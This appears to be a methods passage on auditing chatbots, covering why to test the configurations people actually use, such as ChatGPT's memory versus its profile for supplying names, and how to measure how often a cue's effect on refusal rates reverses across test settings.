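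The auditor should also test the configuration people use. Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through two ChatGPT features, a profile the user writes and a memory the system keeps. With GPT-4o mini, the rates of harmful stereotypes across tasks were about twice as high when the name came from memory. Outsiders can imitate the profile through OpenAI's programming interface, using instructions the researchers published, but they could not reproduce the memory exactly. Even a careful outside audit could therefore have found about half the rate that users with stored names experienced. ChatGPT had access to a user's name in only about 15% of conversations at the time, so how often each feature is used matters as well as its effect.

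If an auditor can't identify one typical configuration, it is better to test several and report where the effect held. Li and colleagues' measure of unstable rankings can be adapted to the two arms of an audit:

share of settings that disagree = min(N₊, N₋) / N

N₊ is the number of settings in which the cue raises refusals, N₋ the number in which it lowers them, and N the total. Suppose an auditor tests the lawyer phrase in 12 settings, covering every combination of three formats, two system prompts and two conversation lengths. Refusals rise by 2 to 21 points in ten settings and fall by 1 and 3 points in the other two. The share of settings in which the effect runs opposite to the majority is 2/12, or 17%.

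The measure ignores the size of each gap and its margin of error, so a cue with no effect would give a share near 50% by chance. The auditor should publish all 12 gaps with their margins of error. If the two decreases are within the margin of error, the results are compatible with an increase everywhere. If both exceed it and occur in long conversations, the auditor should limit the claim to short conversations.
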